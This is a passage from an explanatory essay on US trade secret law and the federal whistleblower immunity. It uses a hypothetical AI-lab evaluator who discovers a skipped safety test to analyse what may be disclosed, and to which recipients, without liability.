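# Trade secret law and the line between whistleblowing and leaking to a competitor

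## Trade secrets, confidentiality duties and the people a report can go to

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. *An Introduction to Trade Secrets Law in the United States* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) includes search engine algorithms, soft drink formulas and supplier lists among its examples. A trade secret can last as long as the secrecy does, whereas a patent typically expires after about 20 years, but the protection is weaker. The owner can sue people who wrongfully take, reveal or use the secret, but not a competitor who discovers it independently or works it out by taking apart a finished product.

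Evidence of wrongdoing inside a company is often in the same documents as the company's trade secrets. An insider (a current or former employee or contractor who knows of a suspected breach) may therefore expose misconduct and disclose a trade secret in a single email. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It gives no such immunity for telling a rival (a company that competes with the secret's owner). This limit matters in artificial intelligence because several developers may make the same promise about testing, safeguards or limits. If one of them breaks this shared safety commitment, a rival that has kept it may want to know more than any other company does.

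### What counts as a trade secret

The federal definition is in section 1839 of the criminal code, which govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* reproduces. It covers "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information", including methods, procedures, designs and computer code, in any medium. Such information is a trade secret if it meets two conditions:

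- its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret; and
- it has independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

The second condition once referred to "the public". Congress changed the wording in 2016 to match state law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains. Under the old wording, a fact known to every firm in an industry might still have counted as secret if the public did not know it. The condition now refers to people who could make money from the information, mostly competitors.

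To meet the requirement of reasonable measures, companies typically limit access to staff who need the information, secure their networks and require employees to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal confidential information. The measures need not be perfect. In a criminal case over Goodyear's tyre-assembly machines, an appeals court thought that a fence, a checkpoint, confidentiality agreements and a ban on photographs could satisfy a jury. The court added that a company does not have to keep machines secret from employees who need them for their work. So information can remain a trade secret even if many people inside the company know it.

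### Acquisition, disclosure and use

Knowing a secret is not unlawful. The wrong is misappropriation, which section 1839 divides into acquisition, disclosure and use.

A person wrongfully acquires a trade secret if they know, or have reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are not improper means.

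Disclosing or using a trade secret without the owner's consent is wrongful if the person used improper means to learn it. It is also wrongful if the person knew, or had reason to know, that the secret came with a duty to protect it, or came through someone who owed the owner such a duty or had used improper means. A further provision covers people who learn a secret by accident and realise that they have done so before they have materially changed their position. The definition therefore applies both to an insider who talks and to a listener who uses or discloses the secret with reason to know that the insider was bound to keep quiet.

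An insider who copies documents home "just in case" may give the employer a trade secret claim even without using or disclosing them. In *AUA Private Equity Partners, LLC v. Soto* (2018), Judge Gregory Woods considered a complaint against a vice president at a New York investment firm. The firm alleged that she sensed it was about to dismiss her, uploaded its files to her personal Google Drive on a Friday and wiped her work laptop. The firm dismissed her the following Monday. She argued that the federal claim failed because the firm had not adequately alleged that she used or disclosed anything. Woods disagreed because acquisition is a separate basis for liability. He also distinguished access from possession. The firm had let her see the files to do her job, but its policies forbade copying them to outside cloud storage, so the upload could plausibly count as the moment she acquired them.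 Woods was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so he assumed the firm's allegations were true.

### The layers of law that apply to one act

Courts and scholars have argued for more than a century about whether trade secret law belongs to contract, tort, property or criminal law (Lemley, 2008, *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*). In practice, several of these can apply to an insider at once.

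| Layer | Who brings the case | What that party has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Federal civil claim | The owner of the secret | Misappropriation of a trade secret that relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
| State civil claim | The owner of the secret | Broadly the same in most states, with local variations |
| Federal crime of trade secret theft | Federal prosecutors | Knowing theft, copying, sending or receipt of a trade secret without authorisation, with intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intending or knowing that the owner will suffer injury |
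| Breach of contract | The other party to the contract, usually the employer | A binding promise of confidentiality, and a breach of it |

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) of 2016 created the federal civil claim. Under section 1836, as published on govinfo, an owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have with reasonable diligence. A court can order both damages and an injunction. Congress left the existing state claims in place, so an owner can bring federal and state claims over the same disclosure.

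Most state law follows the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a 1979 model statute that states have enacted with variations. New York has not adopted it and relies on judge-made law. The Congressional Research Service also lists North Carolina as outside the model, with a similar statute of its own, but the Chambers practice guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) counts only New York. New York's separate law can matter because its test is whether the defendant *used* the secret in breach of an agreement, a confidential relationship or a duty, or after discovering it by improper means. The federal statute, by contrast, lists acquisition and disclosure as wrongs in their own right.

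Section 1832, in govinfo's text, allows up to 10 years in prison for an individual who steals a trade secret, or who attempts or conspires to do so. But the crime is harder to prove than a civil claim, because it requires an intent to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than the owner. The Congressional Research Service reads this to mean that there is no offence without an intended economic benefit. The benefit need not materialise, and it need not go to the person who took the secret. Prosecutors also don't have to prove malice towards the owner. It is enough that the defendant was practically certain of causing the owner some disadvantage. A civil claim doesn't require proof of an economic purpose, so a disclosure that prosecutors could not charge may still lead to a lawsuit.

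Insiders are most likely to underestimate their contractual duties. An NDA can cover confidential information that doesn't qualify as a trade secret, so an insider who defeats a trade secret claim may still lose on the contract. Insiders who signed nothing may still have a duty of confidentiality. Lemley notes that courts hold that most employees owe an implied duty to protect their employer's secrets, although courts also cut back written promises that go further than public policy allows. In *Soto*, the employer relied on an offer letter, a compliance manual and a staff handbook, and sued under the DTSA, for misappropriation under New York law, and for breach of contract.

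### Why the recipient matters

The harm from disclosing a trade secret depends on who receives it, for reasons the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had submitted health, safety and environmental data on its pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and consider them when other companies applied to register products. The Court reasoned that a trade secret's economic value lies in the advantage over competitors that comes from exclusive access. Disclosure to others, or use by them, would destroy that advantage even if Monsanto still found the data useful. The Court also held that an owner who reveals a secret to people with no obligation to keep it confidential loses the property right in it.

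By that reasoning, a trade secret keeps most of its value when it is disclosed to someone who must keep it confidential and does not compete with the owner, because the value comes from keeping it from competitors. The case also shows that safety data can be a trade secret, since both sides accepted that much of what Monsanto had submitted contained or related to trade secrets.

Courts often add that the loss is permanent. In 1984 a federal appeals court observed that a trade secret, "once lost, is lost forever". The same court narrowed that remark in *Faiveley Transport Malmo AB v. Wabtec Corporation* (2009), a case about a manufacturer of New York subway brakes that had probably misused a former licensor's secrets. Judge José Cabranes pointed out that a company that has wrongly obtained a secret often has as much reason as the owner to keep it from everyone else. If the company only wants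 to use the secret for profit, money will often repair the harm, and a court should not presume that the harm is irreparable. That presumption may fit cases where the secret is likely to spread further.

A leak to one rival does not always end the secret, but it does end the owner's advantage over that rival. A judge can order a company to return documents or stop selling a product, but cannot erase what its engineers remember. In *Faiveley*, the manufacturer's first attempt to reverse engineer the brake produced no usable drawings. For the second, it gave a key role to an employee who had worked with the licensor's drawings for years, and the trial court found that the process then made important use of the licensor's secrets.

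AI developers already sue over trade secrets. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok chatbot to take to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI separately. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI for good in June 2026. She held that asking a recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She also found that xAI had failed to show that Li disclosed its secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Her ruling did not decide the suit against Li. An insider and the company he talks to can each be sued, and the suits may end differently.

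### The running case: an evaluator and a 12-page memo

Two hypothetical frontier developers, Lab A and Lab B, train the most capable AI models and compete for the same customers. Both have promised to run the same safety test before releasing a new model. An evaluator at Lab A, who has signed an NDA, discovers that the company released its latest model without running the test.

The evaluator holds a 12-page internal memo, which contains:

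- the fact that Lab A skipped the test;
- the results of earlier tests on the model; and
- details of how Lab A trained it.

The training details are the clearest trade secret. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a blog post from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, argues that frontier models' training methods and weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) "comfortably" meet the federal definition. The earlier results resemble Monsanto's safety data and could qualify if competitors would learn something valuable from them. The bare fact that a test was skipped is much less clearly valuable in that way, although the NDA may cover it anyway.

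Reading the memo at work, as part of the job, is not misappropriation. Sending a copy to a personal account might be acquisition, under the reasoning in *Soto*. Giving the training details to someone outside the company would be disclosure, and if engineers at Lab B then adjusted their own training based on them, that would be use. The federal immunity is for reports of suspected violations of law, and Lab A's broken promise is not necessarily one.

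The evaluator could hand over the whole memo, remove some of the pages, or say one sentence over the phone. The possible recipients are:

- a manager at Lab A;
- an attorney whom the evaluator consults for advice;
- a state or federal authority;
- a journalist;
- an independent safety organisation, which might act as an intermediary, receiving the report and deciding what, if anything, to pass on;
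- a friend who works at Lab B; and
- Lab B's lawyers, who are attorneys but whose client is the rival.

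## Separating the evidence of a breach from the trade secrets around it

The trade secret risk depends first on what the report contains, whichever recipient the evaluator chooses. The federal statute lists "compilations" among the things that can qualify for protection, so Lab A could argue that the memo as a whole is a trade secret even if some of the facts in it are not. The evaluator can largely avoid that argument by passing on one chosen sentence instead of forwarding the file.

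### Testing each line

A line in the memo has the right kind of economic value only if competitors could profit from it. Embarrassment to the owner isn't enough. When women sued Microsoft for sex discrimination, the company argued that data on the diversity of its workforce were a trade secret. A special master (an official whom a judge appoints to handle part of a case) distinguished strategies, which competitors could use to improve their own business, from data that could only damage a reputation (Graves and Katyal, 2021, *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*). Microsoft had treated the data as confidential, but that did not make them a trade secret.

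The requirement of reasonable protective measures is less useful for separating evidence from trade secrets, because the same passwords and NDAs usually cover every page. It matters when Lab A has already released part of the information without restriction, for example in a blog post, a conference talk or the documentation for an earlier model. The evaluator should check those sources first, because repeating what Lab A has published discloses no secret.

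A line is not secret either if competitors could readily find it out by lawful means. In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (July 2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered who has to prove this. Both companies make components for machines that manufacture computer chips. Three senior engineers left Comet for XP in 2018 with thousands of confidential files and delivered complete designs and a development plan nine days later. A jury awarded Comet $40 million.

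The trial judge had told the jury that XP must prove the designs were readily ascertainable. That is the rule in California, but Comet had dropped its California claims during the trial. Under the federal statute, the owner must prove that its information was *not* readily ascertainable. Both companies accepted on appeal that the instruction was wrong, and the judges disagreed only about whether it had mattered. The majority could not tell what a properly instructed jury would have decided, so it threw out the damages, a permanent injunction and more than $17 million in legal fees, and ordered a new trial over three of the claimed secrets. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented because he thought the evidence was strong enough for Comet to have won anyway. In September Comet asked the Supreme Court for more time to seek review. Its *Application to the Hon. Elena Kagan for an Extension of Time* (2026)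 outlined the question of who must show that such a mistake was harmless, and did not challenge the rule about ready ascertainability.

Two parts of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning help an insider. First, the owner must prove value and secrecy separately. Comet argued that by proving its designs were valuable it had also proved that others could not readily ascertain them. The court disagreed: "Information can be secret without being useful or useful without being secret." Second, the federal test depends on what a competent outsider *could* have learned, regardless of what the defendant actually did. An evaluator who read a fact in the memo can therefore still argue that outside researchers could easily have found it. California's version of the defence is narrower because the defendant must actually have obtained the information lawfully.

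If outsiders can run a public test on a released AI model at little cost, its score on that test is probably readily ascertainable, but the scores of an unreleased version are not. Comet made a similar argument about two of its designs, since the products weren't yet available for anyone to take apart. XP's expert replied that other companies' patents and products already disclosed significant parts of the designs. The appeals court left that dispute to a new jury.

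A lawsuit can still be expensive and long after the ruling. More than eight years after the engineers left Comet, the case was going back for another trial. An employer can also add a California claim, on which the insider would have the burden of proof.

### When the employer has to identify its secrets

An insider facing a lawsuit will want to know which lines the employer considers secret, but the employer can begin a federal case without specifying them, under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc* (2025). Quintara, a DNA-sequencing company, accused a former business partner of taking secrets it described in terms such as "customer database" and "marketing plan". The trial judge, William Alsup, ordered it to number each secret and list its elements, like the claims at the end of a patent. He borrowed this requirement from a California rule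 that owners must identify their secrets with reasonable particularity before discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other. He found Quintara's answer too vague and struck nine of its 11 claimed secrets.

The appeals court reversed that order because the federal statute has no such rule. An owner may have good reason to be imprecise at first, since a precise description can show a competitor where the real secrets are. Eventually the owner must separate its secrets from what people in the trade already know, and "catchall" phrases are not enough. Whether it has done so is a question of fact, which courts should usually settle at trial or at summary judgment (a ruling without a trial, when the important facts are undisputed).

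Lab A could therefore sue over "model development and evaluation information", demand the evaluator's messages through discovery, and say only later whether its claim includes the skipped test. Farella Braun + Martel's *Who Bears the Burden of Proving Whether Trade Secrets Are Readily Ascertainable?* notes, however, that a court might confine early discovery to whether the owner has identified its secrets. An evaluator who has kept an exact record of what they disclosed can also ask the court to focus on those words.

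Where the lawsuit is filed also matters. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, requires an owner to describe its secrets with enough particularity in the complaint itself, according to DLA Piper's *Federal courts split on trade secret identification requirements under the DTSA* (2026). Vague claims can also fail later. Debevoise's *Trade Secrets Spotlight Newsletter* (2026) describes an Eighth Circuit case in which a company named categories such as pricing and business strategy but lost at summary judgment because it had not identified what in them was secret or who had taken it.

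### Can wrongdoing itself be a trade secret?

The federal definition has no express exception for illegal conduct, so the first question is whether the fact of wrongdoing has the kind of value a trade secret must have. In the Monsanto case, the value that mattered was a competitive advantage from exclusive knowledge. Being the only one to know that it skipped a test doesn't help Lab A build a better model. Lab A benefits from hiding the skipped test because customers believe something untrue and might leave if they knew the truth.

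Lab A's lawyers could reply that the definition covers information from whose "disclosure or use" someone else could profit, and Lab B might profit from disclosing the information to Lab A's customers. This reading fits the definition's wording, but it would turn almost any scandal at a company with competitors into a trade secret. It also conflicts with the special master's distinction in the Microsoft case, although that distinction is only modest support because it concerned diversity data and does not bind other courts.

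The value argument fails when the wrongdoing is also a useful technique. Suppose Lab A improved its model by training it on a particular set of unlawfully copied documents. A competitor willing to break the same law could profit from knowing which documents Lab A used. A court would probably have to rely on public policy, rather than the definition of a trade secret, to deny protection. Congress seems to have expected some overlap between secrets and evidence of crime, since the 2016 immunity protects people who disclose "a trade secret" to report a suspected violation. That does not mean Congress regarded the violation itself as the secret.

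Insiders who alleged fraud have lost in court, but the cases Graves and Katyal collect are mainly about documents. In 2007 the Eleventh Circuit upheld an order that stopped former employees of E.A. Renfroe from using or disclosing copies of 15,000 documents about insurance claims. The employees had shared documents with a lawyer, a state attorney general and the FBI to expose suspected fraud. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit ruled against an employee who had taken files from a General Dynamics company. It said anyone relying on a public policy exception would have to show why removing the documents was reasonably necessary. Both cases predate the federal immunity. They show why taking a whole archive is much riskier than reporting what it proves, but neither is good authority for saying that a company can claim the fact of its own fraud as a trade secret.

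Graves, a lawyer in private practice, and Katyal, a law professor, argue that companies increasingly use trade secrecy to protect themselves from scrutiny rather than from competitors. In Texas, companies that had to disclose the chemicals they used in fracking claimed confidentiality 10,120 times in 12,140 reports. When journalists asked the Department of Labor for records of workplace injuries, employers objected that competitors could exploit them. Graves and Katyal believe the employers' real motive was to avoid bad publicity.

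Their examples are better evidence of what companies claim than of what courts accept. Judges ordered the release of the injury records, partly because the employees who could see them were already free to share them. Those cases also arose under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information as well as trade secrets. Still, a weak claim can delay disclosure for years, and the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to silence an employee.

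The best reply to Graves and Katyal is that competitors can learn a lot from facts that don't look commercial. Employers argued that injury reports, which include headcounts and hours worked, would let a competitor estimate a site's capacity and perhaps its insurance costs. Graves and Katyal dismiss this as conjecture, and the employers offered little evidence for it. But Graves and Katyal also discuss a 2019 Supreme Court case in which grocery stores resisted the release of data about a food stamp programme. The stores said competitors would use the data to decide where to build, which is an ordinary commercial decision. The stores won, but the test was whether the owner kept the information private, and the case was not decided under trade secret law.

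An owner's claim that evidence of a breach is itself a trade secret is strong when the owner can explain which decision a competitor would make differently after learning of it. Lab A would struggle to do that for the fact that it skipped a test. A competitor, Lab B, might infer that Lab A was in a hurry, but would learn nothing about how to train a model. A court would therefore probably not treat the fact as a trade secret, though a nondisclosure agreement might still cover it.

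### Sorting the memo

The memo page that records the skipped test also gives the reason it was skipped, the computing power it would have needed, and the launch date of Lab A's next model. The evaluator should classify each of these details separately.

| Line in the memo | Could a competitor profit from it? | Could an outsider readily find it out? | In the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A released the model without running the test | Probably only by embarrassing Lab A | Perhaps, if Lab A normally publishes the results | Yes |
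| A manager dropped the test to meet a deadline | Slightly, because it shows pressure on the schedule | No | Only if the recipient needs the motive |
| The test would have occupied a stated number of chips for three weeks | Yes, because it shows how much computing power Lab A can spare | No | No |
| The released model's scores on a public test | Probably not much | Yes, if the test is cheap to run | Only if they help to prove the breach |
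| The scores of earlier, unreleased versions | Yes, because they show which changes worked | No | No |
| Training data and settings | Yes | No | No |
| The next model's launch date | Yes | Not until Lab A announces it | No |

With the other lines removed, the report can be a single sentence:

> Lab A released its current model without first running the safety test that it had publicly promised to run.

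The release and the promise are already public, so the only new information is that Lab A didn't keep the promise. The sentence contains no scores, no training method and no reason for the decision. The recipient can check the claim by asking Lab A for a dated record of the test. Any proof would then come from Lab A, which is free to disclose its own secrets, publicly or under a confidentiality agreement.

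However, one sentence from an unnamed person is easy to ignore or deny. The evaluator could make the report more credible by adding "I saw an internal record of this", but that may help Lab A identify the evaluator. Attaching the memo page would be even more convincing, but it would also disclose the computing power and the launch date.

### When the breach and the secret are the same information

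Sorting works less well when the proof is technical. Suppose Lab A ran the test on an earlier version of the model, then trained it further. The evaluator can still write that Lab A released a different version from the one it tested. But if Lab A replies that the changes were trivial, the evaluator can rebut that only with the training details. A promise might also require Lab A to delay any model that scores above a certain level on a test of dangerous capabilities. The evidence of a breach is then the score itself, and scores can reveal more than they seem to. In the *Comet* trial, an expert for the owner testified that the owner's performance test data were "the key" to choosing the right components.

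Graves and Katyal describe a fire at a fracking site that sent chemicals into a tributary of the Ohio River and killed more than 70,000 fish. Halliburton took at least five days to tell the federal and state environmental agencies what the chemicals were. Companies in the industry say that competitors could reconstruct their formulas from the names of the ingredients. But doctors and water companies need those same names, so no redaction can both protect the formulas and give them the information they need.

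Timing causes a similar problem. If the evaluator learns that Lab A will launch its next model on 3 March without the test, the date makes the report urgent, but it is also a product plan that could lead a competitor to bring forward its own launch. The evaluator could write that Lab A does not intend to run the promised test before its next release. That protects the date, but the recipient won't know whether they have three days or six months to act. The evaluator could also wait until Lab A announces the launch and the date is no longer secret, but by then it may be too late to prevent the breach. A report that needs the date, the scores or the training details should therefore go only to someone to whom the law allows the evaluator to disclose trade secrets.

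## What the federal immunity protects, clause by clause

Section 1833(b) of the federal criminal code grants immunity from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law. Its main clause protects confidential reports to officials and attorneys, and a second clause protects sealed filings in a lawsuit or other proceeding.

### Where the immunity came from

The original federal trade secret statute of 1996 had a narrower exception. It allowed people to report a suspected violation of law to a government body "if such entity has lawful authority with respect to that violation". It did not cover insiders who reported to the wrong agency or went to a lawyer first. Trade secret owners also could not yet sue under the federal statute, so they sued under state law, where the exception did not apply.

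Berkeley law professor Peter Menell described the resulting problem in *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (2016), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. State courts recognised a limited privilege to disclose trade secrets in the public interest, but whether it applied depended on the nature of the information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the person had obtained the secret. An employer could therefore sue an insider for telling the government, even if the secret went no further. An insider who wanted to know the risk had to consult a lawyer, and companies had also begun to sue whistleblowers' lawyers.

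Menell proposed limiting who could receive the secret. Federal officials are strictly accountable for releasing trade secrets without authorisation, and attorneys must protect their clients' confidences. If an insider tells only these "trusted intermediaries", the government can enforce the law without the secret becoming public. Courts then need not weigh the public interest case by case, because the disclosure does little commercial harm to a legitimate owner.

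An early draft of Menell (2017), *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection*, attracted the attention of congressional staff. Senators Patrick Leahy and Charles Grassley then offered its proposed exception as an amendment to the bill that became the DTSA. Wilmoth (2016), *Whistleblowers Win Big in the Defend Trade Secrets Act*, reported that the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, supported the senators because companies were threatening whistleblowers with trade secret counterclaims.

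The Senate Judiciary Committee accepted Leahy and Grassley's immunity amendment by voice vote without objection, according to its report, *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016). The full Senate passed the bill by 87 votes to 0 on 4 April 2016, according to the Congressional Record's *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2015* (2016). The immunity became law with the same wording as in the proposed amendment.

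Most of the DTSA leaves state law alone, but the immunity overrides it. If Lab A sues in a California court under California's trade secret statute, the evaluator can still rely on the federal immunity. In an estimate printed by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Congressional Budget Office noted that companies would lose damages they could otherwise have won from people who disclosed their secrets to the authorities.

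Rivals don't fit Menell's design. Lab B owes Lab A no duty of secrecy, has no power to enforce the law, and could profit from the secret. The section lists the permitted recipients, and rivals are not among them. The immunity therefore doesn't cover an evaluator who tells Lab B, whether she does it because its engineers would best understand the danger or because she hopes for a job there.

### "An individual"

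The immunity protects "an individual", a wider term than "employee". A contractor, a customer or a former colleague who has learned the secret can qualify.

It is less clear whether a company can claim the immunity. Suppose Lab B receives the memo and forwards it to a state attorney general. If Lab A then sued, Lab B would want the same protection as the evaluator.

The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the same word, "individual", in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012). The plaintiffs had sued the Palestinian Authority and the Palestine Liberation Organization under the Torture Victim Protection Act, which allows lawsuits against "an individual" for torture or extrajudicial killing. The Court held that only a human being can be an "individual" under the Act. That is the word's everyday meaning, and federal statutes routinely distinguish individuals from organisations. For example, the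 general federal law on definitions defines "person" to include certain artificial entities "as well as individuals".

The rest of the trade secret statute also supports reading the immunity in section 1833(b) to exclude companies. The neighbouring criminal provisions apply to "whoever" steals a trade secret and set separate fines for "any organization". Both terms include companies, and Congress used neither in the immunity.

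Breyer, concurring in *Mohamad* (2012), thought that "individual" could sometimes include a corporation and that the word alone did not decide the case, so he also relied on the statute's legislative history. The immunity's own legislative history mostly concerns people. *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017), Menell's post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, quotes a statement by Grassley about "individuals who come forward to report wrongdoing in the workplace".

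Lab B could cite two statements from Congress about the immunity, but both are loose summaries and neither mentions companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee described the immunity as protecting "anyone" who makes a qualifying disclosure, and Leahy's floor statement in the Congressional Record (2016) mentioned protecting "whistleblowers or other litigants".

A court would probably follow the reasoning in *Mohamad* and deny Lab B the immunity, although that case interpreted a different statute and does not settle the meaning of this one. Oddly, a Lab B employee who sent the memo to the attorney general might then be immune while Lab B was not. An independent safety organisation would have the same problem, even if its staff could claim the immunity for themselves.

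### "The disclosure of a trade secret"

The main clause covers only disclosure, one of the three forms of misappropriation. The immunity can apply if the evaluator sends the training details to an official, but it does not cover using those details to build a product.

The immunity applies only to liability under "trade secret law". Menell's original proposal was meant to assure insiders that consulting a lawyer about a report would not breach their NDAs. The enacted immunity clause does not mention contracts, so an employer can at least argue that a claim for breach of an NDA survives.

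### "In confidence", to an official or an attorney

The section does not define "in confidence", but the phrase naturally means that the recipient understands, when receiving the information, that it must stay secret. The evaluator can make this clear by marking the report as containing Lab A's trade secrets and asking the recipient in writing to keep it confidential. Reading the memo aloud at a public hearing would not qualify, even if every panel member were a government official.

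The official can work for the federal government, a state or a local authority, but not for a foreign government. Unlike the 1996 exception, the immunity does not require the official to have authority over the suspected violation. The evaluator can therefore write to a state attorney general without first working out which agency is responsible for AI testing. Choosing a suitable agency still matters, because an official with no power to act may ignore the report.

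If the other conditions are met, the immunity applies as follows to the people the evaluator might tell:

| Recipient | Does the immunity cover the disclosure? |
|---|---|
| A manager at Lab A | No, but Lab A would rarely have a claim, because the secret stays inside the company |
| An attorney whom the evaluator consults | Yes |
| A state or federal authority | Yes |
| A journalist | No |
| An independent safety organisation | Only if telling it counts as telling an official "indirectly" |
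| A friend who works at Lab B | No |
| Lab B's lawyers | Probably not, although they are attorneys |

A disclosure to Lab B's lawyers is a difficult case because the main clause refers to "an attorney" and does not require the attorney to represent the insider. By contrast, the clause on retaliation suits refers to "the attorney of the individual". Read literally, the main clause could cover a disclosure to any lawyer, including one who works for a rival.

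But a disclosure to Lab B's lawyers is unlikely to be "in confidence" in any useful sense. They owe their duties to Lab B and would normally have to tell it about something so important. Menell trusted attorneys because they must protect their clients' confidences, but here the evaluator is not the client. The evaluator should consult an independent attorney instead, and can do so before deciding whether to report anything.

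That attorney may not understand the evidence and would probably need to ask a machine learning expert whether Lab A's extra training made its earlier safety test meaningless, but the section does not mention experts. Katyal noted this gap in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and suggested that there is at least an argument for extending the immunity to cover them. Until a court accepts that argument, the attorney would be safer describing the issue to the expert without revealing Lab A's secrets, or taking the evidence to an agency that has its own experts.

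### Does "indirectly" include a private go-between?

An insider may disclose a secret to an official "either directly or indirectly". An evaluator at a company might prefer an indirect route and give a memo containing the secret to an independent safety organisation, which could combine it with other reports and take them all to a regulator.

The ordinary meaning of "indirectly" supports the evaluator, because a message that reaches an official through someone else reaches the official indirectly. Menell expected lawyers to act as "conduits" to the government, but the section covers attorneys separately, so "indirectly" would add little to the clause if it referred only to them.

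Lab A could reply that a broad reading of "indirectly" would defeat the purpose of a short list of recipients. If any private person can be a go-between, an insider could tell almost anyone and say that the information was on its way to the government. Narrower readings would still give the word some effect. For example, it could cover disclosure through an official's assistant or a contractor who runs an agency's hotline.

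The legislative history doesn't resolve the disagreement, so insiders have reason to treat the question as open. The words were already in Leahy and Grassley's proposed amendment, but the Senate Judiciary Committee left them out of its summary of the clause and did not explain them.

The strength of the evaluator's argument probably depends on the go-between's role. The argument is strongest if the organisation has agreed in writing to keep the memo confidential and deliver it unopened to a named official. It is weaker if the organisation reads the memo and decides whether to forward anything. If it forwards nothing, no official has received the disclosure, even indirectly. The argument is weakest if the go-between is Lab B, because the rival would learn the secret. The evaluator can avoid the question by giving the memo to an attorney, who can then pass it to the official.

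### "Solely" to report or investigate

The word "solely" limits the purpose of the disclosure, but it doesn't require the insider to be free of other feelings. An evaluator who resents a manager can still send a report solely to have an official investigate.

Hoping for a reward should not disqualify an insider either. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post describes federal programmes that pay whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, and Congress probably did not intend the immunity to exclude the people those programmes are meant to attract. But an insider who showed an official the training details in the hope that they would reach Lab B would have a second purpose, and the immunity would not apply.

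The word "investigating" helps insiders who aren't sure what they have found. The evaluator can ask an attorney whether skipping the test was illegal, and the immunity can still apply even if the answer is no.

Who has to prove the purpose is less clear. Menell argues that Congress chose an immunity rather than an ordinary defence to spare insiders a lawsuit. In his view, an insider who swears that the disclosure met the conditions should be free of the claim unless the owner produces concrete evidence that it didn't. The first court to publish a decision on the immunity, in December 2016, instead treated it as a defence that the insider had to support with facts.

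Menell's approach fits the purpose of the immunity better, because an employer could otherwise force almost any insider into litigation by questioning their motives. But the statute does not set out this procedure, so the evaluator should keep evidence of their purpose in disclosing, such as a cover letter that identifies the suspected violation and asks for an investigation.

How much an insider discloses may also matter. Menell notes that, before 2016, some courts required whistleblowers to show that they had provided only relevant information. Section 1833(b) doesn't require this, and an insider often can't tell which pages an investigator will need. Still, Lab A could ask why a report about a skipped test included the launch date of its next model, so the line-by-line sorting of the memo is useful even when the recipient is on the statute's list.

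### Is a broken promise a "violation of law"?

The immunity covers an insider who suspects a violation, even if the suspicion is wrong. It also isn't limited to a list of qualifying laws, which Katyal considers its main virtue because other whistleblower statutes, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud, cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. One court has applied the immunity to a former employee who gave documents to her lawyer for a discrimination case, according to Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers*.

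Conduct that is harmful but legal doesn't qualify. David Levine, a law professor who opposed the DTSA, criticized this limit in *The Defend Trade Secrets Act and Whistleblowers*, an April 2016 post on the Freedom to Tinker blog. His example was the Panama Papers, a huge leak about offshore companies, where much of the scandal was about what the law allowed.

Lab A's promise to run a safety test was voluntary, and breaking a voluntary promise is not by itself a violation of law. People don't usually describe a missed delivery date or an unpaid invoice that way either, though the evaluator could argue that breaching a binding contract is unlawful in a broad sense because the contract creates legal obligations. The discrimination case doesn't support that argument, because it concerned rights under a federal statute. The clause also pairs "violation of law" with reporting to government officials,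 who do not normally enforce private contracts.

The evaluator has a better argument if the broken promise misled people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and Katyal argues that violations of it would fall within the immunity. The facts could then make a large difference:

- If Lab A tells customers that it tests every model before release, and it did not test this one, the evaluator can reasonably suspect deception.
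- If Lab A publicly withdrew the promise before the release, that suspicion is much weaker.
- If Lab A made the promise only to Lab B, in a private contract, breaking it may not have misled any customers.

Some newer laws also make particular AI safety commitments legal duties. If one of them applies to Lab A, the evaluator can cite it directly and does not have to rely on a theory of deception.

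Before disclosing anything, the evaluator should write down which law Lab A may have broken and why. The one-sentence report from the previous section mentions only a broken promise. A version that would fit the immunity better is:

> Lab A tells customers it runs this safety test before every release. It released its current model without running the test, and I suspect this is a deceptive practice under the FTC Act.

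### Sealed filings and retaliation suits

The second clause covers a trade secret in "a complaint or other document filed in a lawsuit or other proceeding", as long as the filing is under seal, which keeps it out of the public record. This clause relies on the seal to protect the secret and does not repeat the first clause's requirements about confidence, officials or a suspected violation.

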